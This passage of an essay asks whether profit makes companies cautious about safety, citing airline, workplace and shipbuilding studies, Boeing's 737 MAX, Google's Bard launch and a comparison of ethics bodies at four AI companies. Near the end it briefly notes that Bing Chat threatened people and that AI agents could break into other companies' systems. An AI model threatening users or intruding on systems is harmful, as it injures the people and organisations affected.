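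For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks over three rounds, and showed them one another's reasons between rounds. The specialists saw the same mismatch, judging AI users and the public the most exposed to harm but giving developers and governments most of the responsibility for preventing it. They also ranked competition between developers among the most severe risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100bn in losses, within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. These findings are expert opinions about the future, not evidence of how rich firms behave.

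When one company cuts its testing to launch sooner, its rivals have more to lose by waiting, so they may cut theirs too. Askell and colleagues argue that the companies may then end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous products. Drug companies also profit from being early, but they do not race in this way. Askell and colleagues' most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. In terms of the rule, H is higher in that industry.

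### Where profit does improve safety

If money matters mainly to firms that are short of it, profit should improve safety most at financially weaker companies. Research on airlines broadly supports this. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents at 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with each airline's operating margin in the previous year. Accidents were events that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. Using the previous year's margin helps separate cause from effect, since an accident can itself reduce profits.

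Rose controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and industry-wide changes in safety over time. An airline with a margin 7.6 percentage points higher had an expected accident rate 7.4% lower. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate was imprecise, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. The link is therefore unlikely to exist only because some airlines had good managers who produced both profits and safety.

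The effect seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. There were too few accidents to prove that the groups differed, so Rose also studied less serious incidents that 26 airlines reported between 1981 and 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reports. At large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports, though a careful airline may report more of its incidents. As possible reasons for the difference, Rose suggested that the largest airlines might find it easier to raise money or that the regulator might watch them more closely.

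In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied injuries at American workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, injuries were about 5.6% higher the following year. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when they compared each workplace only with itself over time, so something else about those firms may explain it.

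Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices. Their estimates imply that a typical increase in cash flow would reduce a firm's injury rate by about 8% to 12%. The effect was greater in firms with more debt, which fits the idea that safety suffers when money is tight. Cohn and Wardlaw also discuss a contrary study by Filer and Golbe, who found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. That study used a small sample and counted violations, which may not track injuries closely.

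These results are good evidence that a shortage of money harms safety, but they are much less informative about Google or Microsoft. Airlines and factories improve safety by spending on maintenance, training and better equipment, which extra profit can fund directly. A chatbot developer also has to delay its release, and a rival can use the delay to win customers however much money the developer has.

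Large companies also sometimes refuse to spend money they have. Cohn and Wardlaw mention a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 employees. BP, one of the world's largest oil companies, could certainly have afforded to replace a worn valve there. Government investigators partly blamed the explosion on the decision not to replace it, which they attributed to pressure to cut costs.

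### Rich firms that fall short of their targets

Spare money may even make managers bolder. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) studied how 11 Japanese shipbuilders reacted between 1974 and 1995 when profits fell below the level they had come to expect. Expanding a shipyard was risky because demand for ships fluctuates widely and specialised machinery is hard to sell. Small shipbuilders expanded less as their results got worse. Large ones showed no clear change on one measure of profit, and on another they took more risks.

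Audia and Greve attribute the difference to what managers pay attention to. When results are poor, managers of a small firm worry about bankruptcy and protect what they have left. Managers of a large firm have less reason to fear bankruptcy, so they focus on the gap between their results and their target, which a bold investment might close. The study covered only 11 firms, and enlarging a shipyard differs from releasing an unsafe product. Still, Google was in a similar position in early 2023, since it could survive a bad launch and its managers were eager to catch up.

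Other researchers expect a threat to make organisations more rigid. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) reviewed earlier work on individuals, groups and organisations and concluded that under threat, people consider less information, leaders take more control, and the organisation falls back on familiar behaviour. Google's leaders did take more control, as Sundar Pichai redirected whole groups and the founders returned to meetings. But the company abandoned its familiar practice of keeping its chatbots private.

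A defender of this threat-rigidity thesis could reply that Google fell back on some other habit, such as building a product from technology it already had. But the thesis is hard to test if almost any reaction can count as a habit. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed four decades of research on the thesis and found that scholars had often strayed from its core arguments. They called for clearer accounts of which threats make organisations rigid and under what conditions.

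If managers care about targets, one could still defend the view that wealth makes firms cautious. Alphabet's profits and share price both fell in 2022, so its managers and investors may have felt that its slack was disappearing, even though the company still had plenty of cash. If so, we could learn little from Bard's launch about how a comfortable firm behaves.

There is good evidence that financial targets affect safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates at firms that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. Magelssen (2017) puts the difference at roughly 12%. The firms with higher injury rates had raised workloads and cut optional spending, apparently to reach the forecast.

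Peter Madsen, a management professor, found a similar pattern in 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*. Accidents were most likely when an airline's financial results were very close to its target. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% the results were above or below the target.

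These findings do not fit Alphabet well. Its operating profit in the last quarter of 2022 was about 17% lower than a year earlier. If its managers aimed to match the previous year, they were far from their target, and under Madsen's pattern they would be expected to take fewer risks. Alphabet's large share buybacks that year also suggest its managers did not feel short of cash, though they may have bought back shares to please worried investors.

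Shrinking slack cannot explain the other launches either. In October 2022, Microsoft was pressing its staff to release OpenAI's models because it saw an opportunity. Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, when Alphabet was earning far more than in 2022. And if a company with more than $100bn can feel too poor to wait, high profits do not reliably make companies cautious, which undermines most of the claim this defence is meant to support.

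### Boeing's answer to Airbus

Boeing made a profit every year while it hurried to develop the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a new model from its European rival Airbus. The MAX entered service in 2017, and two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

Democratic majority staff on the House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for the 737 MAX crashes. They found "tremendous financial pressure" on the 737 MAX programme to compete with Airbus's A320neo. As a result, they wrote, Boeing made extensive efforts to cut costs, keep to its schedule and avoid slowing production. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Some Boeing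 employees who did certification work for the FAA had not told it about possible safety problems.

AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes this account, calling the finding about financial pressure the most glaring error and criticising the committee for relying on the general press. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing responded to the preliminary findings by saying only that it had cooperated with the committee and would review them.

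If the committee was right, Boeing's managers probably misjudged the chance of a failure more than how much harm it would do. A crash can kill hundreds of people and ruin an aircraft's reputation, so H was clearly enormous. Δq is much harder to estimate, and the people who estimate it often want to launch. Askell and colleagues warn that a company will spend too little on safety if it is overconfident about its product. Listening to worried specialists is one protection against this, but FAA managers overruled their specialists on the MAX, and Google's managers reportedly set aside their specialists' concerns about Bard.

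Boeing's case shows that neither profit nor the risk of a terrible failure reliably keeps a company from rushing. It does not show how common such rushing is, because Congress does not investigate rushed products that turn out well.

### Frimpong's comparison of four AI companies

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI using company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company still has ethics staff and review procedures, but they have little influence on its decisions. This differs from what is usually called ethics washing, where a company adopts ethical language mainly to look good. Ethics suppression can happen even where managers sincerely believe in their published principles.

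For each company, Frimpong asked what ethics bodies it had, whether they could influence a launch, and whether staff could get their concerns acted on. Frimpong also looked for signs of competitive pressure and examined how each dispute ended. All four companies had prominent ethics structures, but Frimpong concluded that these had less power than their prominence suggested, and that competition left less time for review. Conflict was least visible at Microsoft.

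OpenAI was losing money while the other three companies were very profitable, so a pattern shared by all four would suggest that profit gave little protection. But Frimpong did not measure profit. Frimpong also deliberately picked companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over ethics, which makes it impossible to tell whether competition caused the pattern. A fairer test would include a company under little pressure, or one whose reviewers kept their power when the pressure rose.

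Much of the case against Google concerns the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, which happened well before ChatGPT threatened the company, so Google may have weakened its critics for reasons that had little to do with a race.

Frimpong acknowledges working alone and relying on public material, without interviews or internal records. Such material mostly covers disputes that someone leaked or a court exposed, so a secretive company can appear to have less internal conflict than it has. Frimpong's choice of documents also leaves out Microsoft's unapproved test in India and the closure of its Ethics and Society team, either of which would have made the conflict there look much sharper.

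Frimpong recommends giving reviewers the power to delay a launch and setting minimum periods for testing. These proposals make sense even if the comparison cannot prove the explanation, because they would take part of the decision away from the managers who have the most to gain from an early launch.

### The rising cost of a failure

Failures are probably becoming more harmful as companies move from chatbots to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. Bing Chat could only threaten people, but an agent with access to other computers could do real damage.

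If an AI agent broke into another company's systems, that company would be more likely to notice the harm and know who to blame than a user who believes a chatbot's false answer. The developer should therefore bear more of the cost.

A higher H could make waiting the better choice in the Google example. If a failure would cost the company $10bn, raising its probability by 20 percentage points would cost $2bn on average, more than the $800m gained by launching early. But companies also expect agents to bring in a lot of money, and a larger V favors launching early.
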